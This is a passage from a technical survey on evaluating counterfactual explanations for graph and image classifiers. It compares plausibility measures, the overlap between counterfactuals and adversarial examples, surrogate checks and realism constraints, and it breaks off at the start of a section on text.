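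Each measure can miss unrealistic images. IM1 is 1 whether both autoencoders reconstruct an image equally badly or equally well. Moran's I is high for a smooth blob that looks like no digit.

Kareem and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the images in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Measures compared | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
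| --- | --- | --- |
| IM1 and similarity to the new class | 0.014 | −0.066 |
| Moran's I and similarity to the new class | 0.262 | 0.17 |

If the measures agreed, the values in the first row would be strongly negative, because low IM1 and high similarity are both good, but they are close to zero. The values in the second row would be strongly positive, but they are only weakly positive. Small samples can't explain this, since Kareem and colleagues compared 22,877 MNIST images and 12,353 CIFAR-10 images. They also found that the agreement between Moran's I and similarity came mainly from alibi-Proto-CF, whose images scored poorly on both.

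Yet alibi-Proto-CF had the best average IM1 on both datasets. On MNIST, its IM1 was 1.08, against 1.60 for the next best explainer, while its similarity to the new class was only 0.14, against at least 0.50 for the others. Its search includes an autoencoder loss, so it optimized something close to what IM1 measures. IM1 alone would have ranked it the most realistic explainer, although the other two measures ranked it the least realistic.

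Kareem and colleagues conclude that the measures capture different aspects of plausibility and that one is not enough. Some of the measures may hardly capture realism at all, and correlations alone can't show whether they do. Kareem and colleagues' evidence comes from images, but the results on Mutagenicity suggest that measures can disagree on graphs too. A score based on the amount of change would probably rank XPlore's edits above CF²'s, because XPlore changes fewer bonds, but RDKit accepts far more of CF²'s edits.

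A basic check is to score real, unedited inputs and see how many the measure accepts. Bechtoldt and Bender did this with RDKit and found that it wrongly rejects about one in nine Benzene molecules. The same check would not be informative for Zhang and colleagues' score, because every unedited graph gets a perfect 1.

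## Telling an explanation from an adversarial example

An edit can flip the prediction, be small and look realistic, and still produce an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. A well-known case is a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled as a rifle. People build adversarial examples to find or exploit weaknesses in a classifier, and counterfactual explanations to understand its predictions, but both involve searching for a small change that alters the output.

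### The same search

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write the two searches as a single problem. Given a classifier f and an input x with prediction y, find the edited input x′ that

minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′, where y′ ≠ y

As before, d is a measure of distance. Nothing in the problem depends on what the edit is for.

For graphs, Zhang and colleagues define the two tasks separately. In simplified notation, G is the original graph, G′ is the edited graph, and κ is the maximum number of edits allowed.

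| Task | Aim | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual explanation | f(G′) ≠ f(G) | At most κ edits |
| Attack on a trained classifier | Make the error of f(G′) against the true label as large as possible | At most κ edits |

If the classifier was right about the original graph, its prediction is the true label, so an explainer and an attack both move away from the same label. The only difference left is that an explainer can stop once the prediction flips, while an attack gains from making the error larger.

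Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, show that some explainers and attacks even return the same edit. They assume that the classifier's score is roughly linear near the input, with weights w. The smallest change in straight-line distance that brings the score from f(x) to a target s is then

δ = (s − f(x)) w / ‖w‖²

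When s is set to the boundary between the classes, DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers, takes the same step. In the earlier example with features A and B, the explainer and the attack would both raise A by 0.12 and B by 0.16.

Requiring realistic edits doesn't separate explanations from adversarial examples either. The explainer C-CHVAE and a method for making "natural" adversarial examples both search among inputs that a generative network can produce. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the two methods have identical objectives if they use the same network and every feature can be changed. In experiments on tabular data from areas such as lending and criminal justice, these two methods produced more similar outputs than the other pairs of methods tested.

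### Where the difference might lie

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but they saw two differences. Attacks usually make tiny changes to many variables, whereas a good explanation changes few. The images altered by attacks also would not occur in the real world, so they don't describe a possible world in Lewis's sense.

Browne and Swift reject both sparsity and the ability to occur in the world as ways to tell an explanation from an adversarial example. Other researchers have made image classifiers fail by changing one pixel. That is the sparsest possible edit, but it doesn't explain the classifier's decision. Adversarial images also fool classifiers when printed and photographed, so they can occur in the world.

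Browne and Swift instead argue that the difference lies in what the inputs mean to people. "Your income was too low" is an explanation because people understand income and how it relates to loans. "This pixel was not red enough" comes from the same calculation but gives nobody a reason. Browne and Swift conclude that explaining an image classifier would require counterfactuals about meaningful features inside the network, such as a unit that responds to hubcaps, if such features exist.

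On this view, the same explainer could produce an explanation on one graph dataset and an adversarial example on another. A link between Alice and a peer means something to a loan officer, but the nodes in BA-Shapes have no features and represent nothing, so a link between two of them is closer to a pixel. This is a reasonable account of what people find useful, but it gives an evaluator nothing to measure.

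Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that researchers have also built attacks for tabular data by changing features that experts consider irrelevant, so an example with meaningful features can still be an attack. Freiesleben uses the true label to distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactuals. The classifier must get an adversarial example wrong, but it may get a counterfactual right or wrong.

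The argument uses an imaginary classifier that never makes mistakes. Given a handwritten 3, we can search for the most similar image that the classifier labels as a 9. Because the classifier is perfect, that image really is a 9. This classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two can't be the same thing.

Freiesleben's two definitions also differ on distance. A counterfactual is the closest input with a different prediction, while an adversarial example can be any input within a chosen distance that gets a different and wrong prediction. Closeness matters for explanation because a more distant input may include changes that had no effect on the prediction. If the edited loan application also changed the applicant's gender from female to male, she might think her gender had mattered when it hadn't.

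An edit can produce both an adversarial example and a counterfactual. The edge that InduCE added in Tree-Cycles left the ring intact, so the new prediction was wrong and the edited graph was adversarial. If no smaller edit would have flipped the prediction, the graph was also a counterfactual.

Freiesleben's distinction seems right as a definition, but it is hard to use for evaluation. It requires the true label of the edited input, which is unknown if the edit produces a molecule that no chemist has tested for DNA damage. It also ignores why the classifier changed its prediction. If adding a link to a billionaire gets Alice her loan, the approval is correct under the loan rule, so the edit isn't adversarial, even if the classifier responded only to the billionaire's income.

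### Why small edits often find mistakes

Freiesleben suggests why the search tends to produce adversarial examples for images and sensible counterfactuals for loan forms. There are far more possible images than training images, and the training images of different classes are far apart. The nearest input with a different prediction therefore probably doesn't resemble anything in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable on such inputs. A loan form has fewer variables, with simpler relationships between them.

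Graphs are probably closer to images in this respect. Even a small graph has far more possible arrangements of edges than the training data can cover, so a search that can add any edge has many chances to find an arrangement that the classifier gets wrong.

The result also depends on the classifier's training. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) reports that ordinary image classifiers change their predictions after alterations too small to see, and therefore treats resistance to such alterations as necessary for useful visual counterfactuals. This helps someone who is still choosing a classifier, but retraining one already in use would produce explanations of a different model.

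### Attacks as a source of edits

Zhang and colleagues use the overlap between explanations and attacks. Explainers for graphs have mostly deleted edges, whereas attacks mostly add them, and attack researchers have developed efficient ways to find a few influential additions among a huge number of possible ones. Zhang and colleagues' explainer uses an existing attack method, GOttack, to shortlist edges to add. It combines these with the existing edges near the target node, then searches the list for a small edit that flips the prediction.

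*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) takes a similar approach to images. It leaves the classifier unchanged and passes the attack through a diffusion model, which filters out imperceptible noise so that the remaining changes are meaningful to people.

An edit isn't necessarily adversarial just because an attack found the candidate edges. But the attack chooses edges to cause errors, so the later steps have to remove the misleading ones. Zhang and colleagues penalize the number of edits and changes in local structure. Neither penalty can detect an edge that flips the prediction only because of a quirk in the classifier.

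Their results don't show how many of the edits are adversarial in Freiesleben's sense. The "misclassification rate" they report is a flip rate, because it compares the new prediction with the classifier's original prediction instead of the true label.

### Attacks scored as explainers

Attacks do well on flip rate, as we would expect if they and explainers perform nearly the same search. Zhang and colleagues compared ten methods, including two attacks, on six datasets. The table gives average ranks, where 1 is best.

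| Method | Flip rate | Drop in confidence | Number of edits | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues' explainer | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Nettack (attack) | 3.3 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 4.7 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| GOttack (attack) | 4.8 | 4.3 | 8.8 | 8.0 |

Nettack came second on both flip rate and drop in confidence, behind only the explainer that borrows from an attack. It had an advantage over some of the explainers because it could add edges, while they could only delete them.

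Both attacks rank poorly in the last two columns, partly because they never stopped before making all five allowed edits. This worsened their plausibility scores as well as their edit counts.

Mohammadi and colleagues ran a more even comparison on BA-Shapes. They allowed Nettack only to delete edges, and only within three steps of the target node, to match the limits on the explainers. They then measured necessity at fixed numbers of deletions. With few deletions, Nettack flipped more predictions than CF² and CF-GNNExplainer.

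Nettack, an adversarial attack, flipped more predictions than two dedicated explainers at equal edit sparsity. Anyone who judges counterfactuals only by flips and sparsity, as is usual, would have to call Nettack the better explainer for small edits. Avoiding that conclusion requires saying what else an explanation needs. Mohammadi and colleagues don't report whether Nettack's deletions fell inside the planted houses, which would have helped show whether it had found the same evidence as the explainers or a different weakness.

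On graph classification the attack lost. Mohammadi and colleagues compared Meta Attack with GCFExplainer on Mutagenicity. GCFExplainer doesn't explain one molecule at a time. It looks for a small set of counterfactual molecules that can serve for many inputs. They scored this with two measures:

- Coverage is the share of input molecules that have a counterfactual from the set within a chosen distance.
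- Cost is the distance from the input molecules to their nearest counterfactuals in the set.

GCFExplainer had higher coverage and lower cost. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are less effective for producing diverse, interpretable explanations. But neither score measures interpretability, and both measure what GCFExplainer was built to do. Meta Attack is designed to damage a classifier's overall performance, not to find a compact set of nearby molecules. Each task was tested with only one attack and one dataset, so the two results don't show that attacks are generally better at explaining nodes and worse at explaining graphs.

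### Checking the flip with a second classifier

Bechtoldt and Bender try to separate explanations from adversarial examples without using true labels. They train a surrogate classifier to imitate the original, then check whether edits that flip the original's prediction also flip the surrogate's. Both classifiers should learn the broad patterns in the data, but each should have its own quirks from training. An edit that exploits a quirk of the original should therefore not flip the surrogate's prediction.

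The method comes from research on images. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) proposed an "oracle score", the share of counterfactuals that both the classifier and a second model put in the target class. The score assumes that tiny adversarial changes are specific to one model. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) argued that even a realistic edit may exploit a local irregularity in the classifier, particularly if the explainer looks for the smallest edit. Bechtoldt and Bender adapt this reasoning to graphs.

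Bechtoldt and Bender calculate two rates:

non-adversarial rate = (flips that the surrogate confirms) / (all flips)

non-adversarial flip rate = (flips that the surrogate confirms) / (all inputs)

Suppose an explainer flips 40 of 100 predictions and the surrogate confirms 30 of those flips. The confirmation rate is 75% of the flips, or 30% of all inputs. The second rate is the first multiplied by the flip rate, so it also counts the inputs on which the explainer failed.

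The table gives the results for Mutagenicity with the shared GCN.

| Explainer | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Non-adversarial flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDCE-I | 0.970 | 0.913 | 0.886 |
| XPlore | 0.922 | 0.635 | 0.586 |
| C2Explainer | 0.688 | 0.811 | 0.558 |
| CF² | 0.622 | 0.820 | 0.510 |
| UCExplainer | 0.158 | 0.937 | 0.148 |
| D4Explainer | 0.138 | 0.957 | 0.132 |

XPlore's flip rate is nearly as high as that of GDCE-I, Bechtoldt and Bender's own explainer. But the surrogate rejects more than a third of XPlore's flips, which leaves XPlore 30 percentage points behind GDCE-I and about level with C2Explainer. This is possibly because XPlore's search follows the classifier's gradients, so it can exploit the exact weights. GDCE-I's search doesn't follow those gradients, although its diffusion model also learns from the classifier's predictions.

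The non-adversarial rate is misleading on its own because it covers only the graphs that a method flips. D4Explainer has the highest non-adversarial rate in the table but the lowest flip rate. On Benzene, its non-adversarial rate is 1.000, but it flips only 29% of graphs, while GDCE-I has a rate of 0.966 and flips 89%. GDCE-I therefore produces confirmed flips for 85.8% of all graphs, compared with 29.0% for D4Explainer.

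Steering more strongly toward a flip may make the flip less likely to carry over. When Bechtoldt and Bender strengthened GDCE-I's steering to get more flips, its non-adversarial rate fell from 0.944 to about 0.9. This drop is no larger than the variation between runs at the weakest setting, so it is only weak evidence of a trade-off.

### What the surrogate can miss

The test can reject a good explanation if the two classifiers place a similar boundary at slightly different points. Suppose one approves loans above an income of £30,000 and the other above £30,500. Raising an applicant's income to £30,100 flips only the first classifier's prediction, although both use income in the same way. Raising it to £31,000 flips both predictions. The surrogate test therefore favours larger edits, which conflicts with the aim of changing as little as possible.

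*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same test on images. When an explainer makes several attempts, the paper scores the one that the original classifier assigns to the new class with the most confidence. This reduces the problem because that attempt is less likely to lie just past the boundary, but it may also change more of the image than necessary.

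The opposite error occurs when an adversarial example works on both classifiers. Freiesleben notes that adversarial examples further from the boundary transfer better between models. Two classifiers can also learn the same mistake from the same data, and a surrogate trained on the original classifier's predictions is especially likely to copy its mistakes.

Bechtoldt and Bender's results on Benzene suggest that this happened. In that dataset, a molecule's true label depends on whether it contains a benzene ring. With the classifier that uses bond types, GDCE-I flipped 94.8% of predictions, and the surrogate confirmed all but about 1% of them. Yet 13.6% of the chemically valid edited molecules had not gained or lost a ring as the new prediction required. Valid molecules made up at least 28.6% of the sample, so at least 3.9% of all inputs led to such a mistake. Even if every unconfirmed flip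 were one of these mistakes, the surrogate must have confirmed mistakes for about 3% of inputs, and those edits were adversarial by Freiesleben's definition.

The formula also requires the surrogate to predict the target class for the edited graph, but not to have predicted the original class before the edit. If the surrogate already disagreed with the classifier about the unedited graph, an edit that doesn't change the surrogate's prediction counts as confirmed. The two classifiers are most likely to disagree about inputs near the boundary, which are also the easiest to flip, so this could raise the non-adversarial rate of explainers that succeed only on easy inputs. Leaving out inputs on which the classifiers disagreed before the edit would fix this. Bechtoldt and Bender don't report how many there were, or the surrogate's design and accuracy.

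*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* acknowledges a more general problem, that the score may reflect the second model more than the one being explained. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) provides some reassurance. It scored edited X-rays with six independently trained classifiers of noticeably different quality and compared how they ranked the methods. The rankings had an average Kendall's correlation of 0.949, so two classifiers put about 97% of pairs of methods in the same order on average.

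These six classifiers judged whether the X-ray showed the intended condition, and they weren't trained to imitate the model being explained. The result supports using a second model to rank methods, but it doesn't show that the percentage of confirmed flips would stay the same with another surrogate. A graph study could check this with little extra work by training several surrogates and reporting the range of percentages.

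### Flips that only one model makes

The most serious objection to the surrogate test is that a flip found in only one model is still a fact about that model. If one odd change would make a bank's classifier approve Alice, how a second classifier would respond is irrelevant to her application. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a woman who trusts a stranger because he is a Capricorn. Her reason is unusual, but it would be strange to reject it because her sister doesn't share it.

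The objection is particularly strong when the goal is to find faults. A developer wants to know about a weakness even if only the deployed model has it, because that is the model that will fail. The surrogate test would label a flip that exposes such a weakness as adversarial and remove it from the score.

Bechtoldt and Bender's reasoning suggests that people usually want to learn from an explanation something about how the classifier behaves beyond one input. A flip caused by a local irregularity shows how the classifier treats one edited graph but gives little information about what it does elsewhere. If Alice learns that a link to person 512 would get her the loan, she may infer that she needs more connections. That inference fails if a link to person 513 would leave her rejected.

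The reply is right about what people want from an explanation, but the surrogate test measures it only indirectly, because it tests how a second model behaves rather than how the first model behaves on other inputs.

| | The edit works on many similar inputs | The edit works on one input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The surrogate also flips | A pattern that both models learned | A mistake that both models share |
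| The surrogate doesn't flip | A habit of the original model | An isolated quirk |

The reply justifies distrust of the right-hand column, while the surrogate test rejects the bottom row. Both count against isolated quirks, but only the surrogate test counts against a habit of the original model that no surrogate shares, such as approving anyone linked to person 512. That habit could affect hundreds of applicants, and an explanation that revealed it would be faithful and useful.

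A more direct test would use the original classifier. One of Bechtoldt and Bender's conditions for a faithful counterfactual is that most realistic graphs close to the edited one should also receive the new prediction. They use a surrogate partly because there are too many nearby graphs to check and it is hard to know which are realistic. But an evaluator could check a sample, for example by creating 100 variants of Alice's edited network, each with one further plausible edit, and counting how often she is still approved. Adding the same kind of link to other rejected applicants' networks would then show whether the classifier responds to such links more generally.

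## Whether realism hides what the model does

Checking only plausible variants of Alice's network would miss any unrealistic change that the classifier responds to. A change can flip the prediction without resembling the data, so requiring plausibility as well can rule out most of the flips an explainer finds. In an example from *PACE* (2026) using tabular data, random search scored 0.778 for flips across 1,000 test cases but only 0.027 for plausibility, which was measured with rules for the domain. PACE's own explainer scored 1 for plausibility because it only searches among changes that satisfy those rules.

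### A bond pattern that never occurs

In ordinary organic molecules, a fluorine atom forms exactly one bond. Suppose classifier A predicts that a molecule is toxic if it has at least three fluorine atoms, and classifier B predicts that it is toxic if it has at least three bonds to fluorine. In real molecules the two counts are always equal, so A and B always agree.

Now take a molecule with two fluorine atoms, which both classifiers predict to be safe.

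| Edit | Possible molecule? | Classifier A | Classifier B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace a hydrogen with a third fluorine | Yes | Flips | Flips |
| Add a second bond to one of the fluorines | No | Doesn't flip | Flips |

An explainer restricted to possible molecules returns the first edit for both classifiers. A chemist might conclude that both count fluorine atoms, which is wrong for B, and would need the impossible molecule to tell the classifiers apart.

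Some explainers produce chemically invalid molecules. *GCFX* (2026) shows examples from GCFExplainer in which a fluorine atom has four bonds and a carbon atom has six. A validity check would discard these molecules, along with anything we could learn from them about the classifier.

This matters if classifier B will also screen structures drawn by software that sometimes makes errors, because a misplaced bond could make it reject a safe molecule. If B only receives real molecules, "too many fluorines" explains its predictions well enough.

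### What a generator contributes

Some explainers impose realism with a generator, a network that learns to produce new inputs resembling its training data. *Generating In-Distribution Counterfactual Explanation for Graph Neural Networks*, presented by Chen, He and colleagues at the AAAI conference in 2026, describes one such explainer, ICExplainer.

ICExplainer adds noise to a graph by randomly switching edges on and off, then trains a network to recover a clean graph. An encoder compresses the original graph into a short list of numbers that guides the recovery. The network outputs a probability for every possible edge, and ICExplainer draws the edited graph from these probabilities. Training minimises

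L = L_dist + L_inf + λL_pred

L_dist penalizes poor recovery of the graph, and L_inf trains the encoder to capture the original graph's structure. L_pred, weighted by λ, is the only term that involves the classifier, and it is small when the classifier gives the edited graph the new label.

The flip therefore comes from the classifier, but some of the edits may come from the generator. Suppose ICExplainer deletes bond a and adds bond b. Perhaps only the deletion affects the classifier, and the generator added b because training molecules without a usually have b. Undoing each edit in turn would detect this, since the prediction would stay flipped without b. But without b, the molecule may lose the realism that the generator provided. This check also can't test edits that the generator never proposes, such as a second bond to fluorine.

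On MUTAG, a small dataset of molecules, ICExplainer flipped 84% of predictions while changing about 5% of the edges. The next best method, CF², flipped 76%. On three artificial datasets, ICExplainer flipped between 94% and 98%.

Chen and colleagues measured realism by comparing statistics of the original and edited graphs, such as how many edges each node has. ICExplainer had the smallest total difference on all four datasets, but its lead on MUTAG was slight (0.163 against 0.168 for ProxyExplainer). These statistics don't include valence, although Chen and colleagues cite it as a reason to want realistic molecules.

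The results also depend on λ, the weight given to the classifier's response. Raising λ should produce more flips, and it did on the dataset with planted rings, but not consistently on BA-2motifs, another artificial dataset. Chen and colleagues suggest that a large λ pushes the edited graphs too far from the original data. The explainer can therefore give different explanations of the same classifier depending on how λ is set.

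Medical images provide clearer evidence of a generator's influence. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) used a generator to turn "healthy" brain scans and skin photographs into "diseased" ones. The edited images were much more alike than the originals. They conclude that the generator had learned a shortcut, turning every image into nearly the same diseased one, but add that shortcuts in the classifier may have made this worse.

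Their own explainer doesn't use a generator. It finds the most similar image that the classifier labels as diseased and identifies pixels that are enough to produce that label. It then moves a small patch of the healthy image towards those pixels' values until the prediction flips. Its best version flipped the prediction for 85% of the brain scans within a modest distance of the originals. It was designed to stay close to the original image, so its advantage over the generators at short distances is expected.

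The more important argument is that requiring medically realistic edits could hide faults that an audit is meant to find. For example, an auditor would want to know if a harmless-looking change makes the classifier predict a tumour.

In *Beyond Edge Deletion*, De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for XPlore, which uses only the classifier's gradients. They argue that an explainer without a generator is easier to inspect and audit. But XPlore did poorly on Bechtoldt and Bender's surrogate and validity checks. Without a generator, it is clearer where an edit came from, but the edit may still exploit an isolated quirk of the classifier.

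Realism can't show that an explanation has anything to do with the classifier. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) makes this point about explanations that give each pixel an importance score. Randomly chosen scores can follow the structure of real images without depending on the classifier.

Replacing a generator and seeing which edits remain is one way to look for its influence. *GRAIL* (2026), which explains predictions for time series, allows such swaps but cautions against choosing the generator whose explanations score as most faithful. Its generator's uncertainty estimates were inaccurate on the kinds of data where its explanations scored best.

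### Inputs that are typical for the classifier

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an edited input should be typical of what the classifier has learned about the new class. Its starting example is an image of a 9 that three explainers turn into a 7. One result still looks like the original 9, one like an adversarial example and one like a real 7. The classifier labels each a 7 with high confidence, so all three pass the flip test. The realistic image came from REVISE, which searches among images that a separate generator can produce, so its realism may not reflect what the classifier has learned.

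A classifier computes a score for each class before converting the scores into probabilities. Altmeyer and colleagues treat an input with a high score for a class as typical of that class. They call the negative of this score the energy, so typical inputs have low energy. Their explainer, ECCCo, minimises

classification loss + λ₁ × distance + λ₂ × energy + λ₃ × uncertainty

The first two terms resemble Wachter and colleagues' formula. The uncertainty term applies conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to determine which labels are reasonable for an input. The penalty grows when several labels are reasonable.

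To measure faithfulness, Altmeyer and colleagues generate samples of what the classifier treats as typical. They start with random inputs and repeatedly adjust them towards lower energy, adding a little noise at each step. Unfaithfulness is the average distance from the counterfactual to these samples, and implausibility is its average distance to real examples of the new class. The table gives their results on California Housing, a dataset of house prices. Lower values are better.

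| Classifier | Explainer | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary networks | Wachter and colleagues' method | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Networks also trained to generate inputs | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Networks also trained to generate inputs | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Networks also trained to generate inputs | Wachter and colleagues' method | 1.71 | 0.99 |

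With ordinary networks, ECCCo produced counterfactuals that were 9% closer to the classifier's samples than Wachter and colleagues' method did, but 72% further from real examples. With networks that had also learned to generate inputs, the conflict between faithfulness and plausibility nearly disappeared. REVISE matched ECCCo on faithfulness, and its counterfactuals were slightly more plausible.

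Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo produces plausible counterfactuals if and only if the classifier has learned a plausible picture of the data. The results fit this pattern, but averages can't establish such a strict rule. The faithfulness score also favours ECCCo, because ECCCo minimises energy and the score compares its counterfactuals with low-energy samples. On handwritten digits, the differences between explainers were tiny. With a simple network, all their unfaithfulness scores lay between 0.243 and 0.248.

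More basically, a classifier's predictions don't determine its energy. Suppose its scores for two classes are 2 and 1, which give probabilities of about 73% and 27%. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the first class's energy from −2 to −7. If the added amount varies from input to input, two classifiers can make identical predictions everywhere and still differ on which inputs are typical. Ordinary training does little to control this amount, but training a network to generate inputs does. ECCCo's measure is therefore most meaningful for networks trained to generate inputs, and on those REVISE did about as well as ECCCo.

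In *Counterfactual Training*, a later paper from an overlapping team, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) generated counterfactuals while training a classifier and used them to make its later counterfactuals more realistic. They tried ECCCo, REVISE and a simple distance-based search on nine datasets. ECCCo generally worked best, reducing the counterfactuals' distance from real examples by about 16% on average compared with ordinary training. But the training formula uses energy, as ECCCo does, which may favour ECCCo, and the experiment didn't test whether ECCCo explains an existing classifier more faithfully.

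### Requiring the new prediction to be true

A counterfactual can be realistic, and typical for the classifier, even when the new prediction is wrong. In *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction Through Uncertainty Quantification*, Teufel, Leinweber and Friederich (2026) also require that prediction to be accurate. They want to use models to learn chemistry, so an explanation has to be right about molecules as well as about the model.

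For a classifier, they call a counterfactual truthful if it flips the prediction and the new label is correct. This excludes adversarial examples in Freiesleben's sense. Their experiments predict a number instead of a class, so they need a different test. Let y be the true value for the original molecule and ε the size of the prediction error, with y′ and ε′ for the edited molecule. The counterfactual is truthful if the ranges

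[y − ε, y + ε] and [y′ − ε′, y′ + ε′]

don't overlap. Suppose the original molecule has a true value of 2.0 and a prediction of 2.1, giving a range of 1.9 to 2.1. If the edited molecule has a true value of 3.0 and a prediction of 3.4, its range is 2.6 to 3.4, so the counterfactual is truthful. If the prediction were 4.2, the range would be 1.8 to 4.2 and the counterfactual would fail, even though the prediction changed by more.

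This test requires the true value for a molecule that may never have been made. Teufel and colleagues therefore used a version of logP that RDKit calculates with a fixed formula. LogP measures how readily a substance dissolves in oil compared with water. They tried every chemically valid single edit to each molecule and kept the ten that changed the prediction most. They then discarded edits whose predictions were too uncertain, using a cutoff that only the most certain fifth of ordinary test molecules would pass.

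| Source of the uncertainty estimate | Truthful before filtering | Gain from filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A network that predicts its own error | 77% | 9 points |
| Disagreement among three networks | 94% | 4 points |
| Both combined | 95% | 5 points |

The gains for the first two methods varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A stricter cutoff raised truthfulness to 100% but left only about 5% of the counterfactuals.

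The starting figures were high partly because logP was easy for the networks, which predicted it almost perfectly. For other molecular properties, the correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error ranged from 0.15 to 0.65, so the filter may be much less reliable for some of them.

For benzoic acid, the filter discarded the edit that changed the prediction most, which added a bond between oxygen and nitrogen, a pattern missing from the dataset. It kept another unusual edit even though the network's prediction for it was badly wrong. For aspirin, it discarded the top-ranked edit even though the network's prediction for it was accurate.

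It makes sense for a chemist who wants reliable predictions to discard the oxygen–nitrogen bond, but that bond may be the most interesting result for someone looking for faults in the network. Scoring by truthfulness, like scoring by planted motifs, marks a counterfactual as a failure when it correctly reveals a model's mistake.

### Why unrealistic flips can mislead

The case for realistic counterfactuals is that training mainly controls how a classifier behaves on inputs like its training data. On other inputs its predictions may be arbitrary, so a flip there may reveal little about the predictions it will make in use.

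Suppose a loan form records income twice, and the two entries always match. One classifier compares the first entry with a threshold. Another compares

first entry + 100 × (second entry − first entry)

with the same threshold. The part in brackets is zero for every real applicant, so the classifiers always agree. For an applicant £1,000 below the threshold, the first classifier requires the first entry to rise by £1,000. The second would flip if only the second entry rose by £10. If the search keeps the entries equal, it returns a rise of £1,000 for both classifiers, which is the advice a real applicant needs.

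*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that, under mild assumptions, for any classifier and any chosen gradient-based explanation, there is another classifier that agrees with the first on all real data but produces the chosen explanation.

Someone could use this freedom to hide discrimination. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an experiment by Slack and colleagues with classifiers that based their predictions for real people entirely on sensitive features such as race. The researchers changed only how the classifiers treated unrealistic inputs, and the resulting explanations gave those features no importance. Testing unrealistic inputs can therefore hide a fault as well as expose one.

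Bechtoldt and Bender go further and make realism a condition of faithfulness. Under their definition, the second bond to fluorine couldn't be a faithful counterfactual for classifier B, even though B counts bonds. This definition suits explanations of predictions on real molecules, but it excludes evidence about how the classifier works.

Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, found that realistic edits can contain more useful information. They used photographs of land birds and water birds, in which the background usually matches the type of bird. They edited each photograph towards a randomly chosen class, labelled it with that class and trained a new classifier on the results. On unedited photographs, the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background was 76% after training on plausible counterfactuals,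 63% with ordinary counterfactuals and 65% with the original photographs.

The plausible edits were also designed to change fewer pixels, so realism may not explain the whole difference. The explainer estimated what was realistic from examples of the new class, so it may have added bird features that the original classifier never used. If so, the edits could be better training data without being better explanations.

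### Choosing a constraint for the purpose

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines the same conflict in methods that score how much each feature contributed to a prediction. One method changes features independently, which can create unrealistic combinations, and the other accounts for correlations between them. In a mortality model that didn't use body mass index, the second method still scored body mass index as contributing because it was correlated with features the model did use.

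In a test on loans, changing the features that the first method ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much more than changing those the second method ranked highest. This test somewhat favours the first method because, like that method, it changed features one at a time without adjusting correlated features. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the second method found more of those genes than the first. The researchers conclude that the right choice depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the world.

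To find a model's faults, a developer should search for counterfactuals without a realism constraint, then judge which prediction flips could matter in use. An impossible molecule, for example, might still reach a classifier through a data error or a deliberate attack.

An edited input meant to explain a decision about a real applicant or molecule should be realistic, since the £10 change to a duplicate income entry helps nobody. If a generator made the input realistic, undoing the edits one at a time helps separate those needed to flip the prediction from those the generator merely added.

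To learn about the world, researchers need to know whether the model's prediction for the edited input is true. Realism and low uncertainty can help a chemist choose which edited molecules to investigate, but only an experiment or a reliable independent calculation can show whether an edit makes a molecule safe.

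## The same criteria applied to text and to language models' accounts of themselves

Text has no equivalent of valence, so researchers who explain text classifiers usually measure realism by fluency, meaning how natural the edited text sounds. They check that the label changes, that few words change and that the result is fluent. *iFlip* (2026), a recent explainer for text, uses all three criteria.

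### One sentence, three edits

Researchers usually measure an edit's size by the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn the original text into the edited one. They often divide this distance by the number of words in the original.

To measure fluency, they run the edited text through a language model, a network that predicts each word from the words before it. Perplexity summarises how badly the model predicted the text:

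perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁))

where T is the number of words and p is the probability that the model gave to each word. (In practice, models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely words. Lower values suggest more natural text.

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) uses the sentence "It is great for kids", which a classifier labels as positive. If a language model gives its five words probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.02, the sentence's perplexity is about 17. The table shows three edits, with made-up probabilities of 0.05 for "not", 0.00002 for "waste", 0.001 for "no" and 0.5 for "one". The other words keep their original probabilities.

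| Edited sentence | Label | Words edited | Distance | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
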